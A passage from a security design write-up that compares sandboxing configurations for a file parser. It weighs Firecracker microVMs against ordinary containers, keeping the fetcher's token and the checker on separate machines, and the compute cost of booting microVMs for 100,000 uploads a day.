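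If the attacker also had an exploit for Firecracker, they could reach the host and interfere with other files being parsed there. They still wouldn't find the fetcher's token, because it is on another machine. The checker should run on another machine too, so that an attacker on the host can't bypass it.

Configuration B needs little compute. A microVM boots in 125 milliseconds, so one machine starting them one after another would spend about three and a half hours a day booting them for 100,000 uploads. Loading the parser would add some time, but a machine can run many microVMs at once. Most of the work is in writing and maintaining the fetcher and the checker.

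A hub that can't run microVMs could use the rest of configuration B with an ordinary container. The attacker would need a container escape to gain more than the table shows. Putting configuration A inside a microVM would help much less, because the attacker would still have the token, the database password and the network connection.
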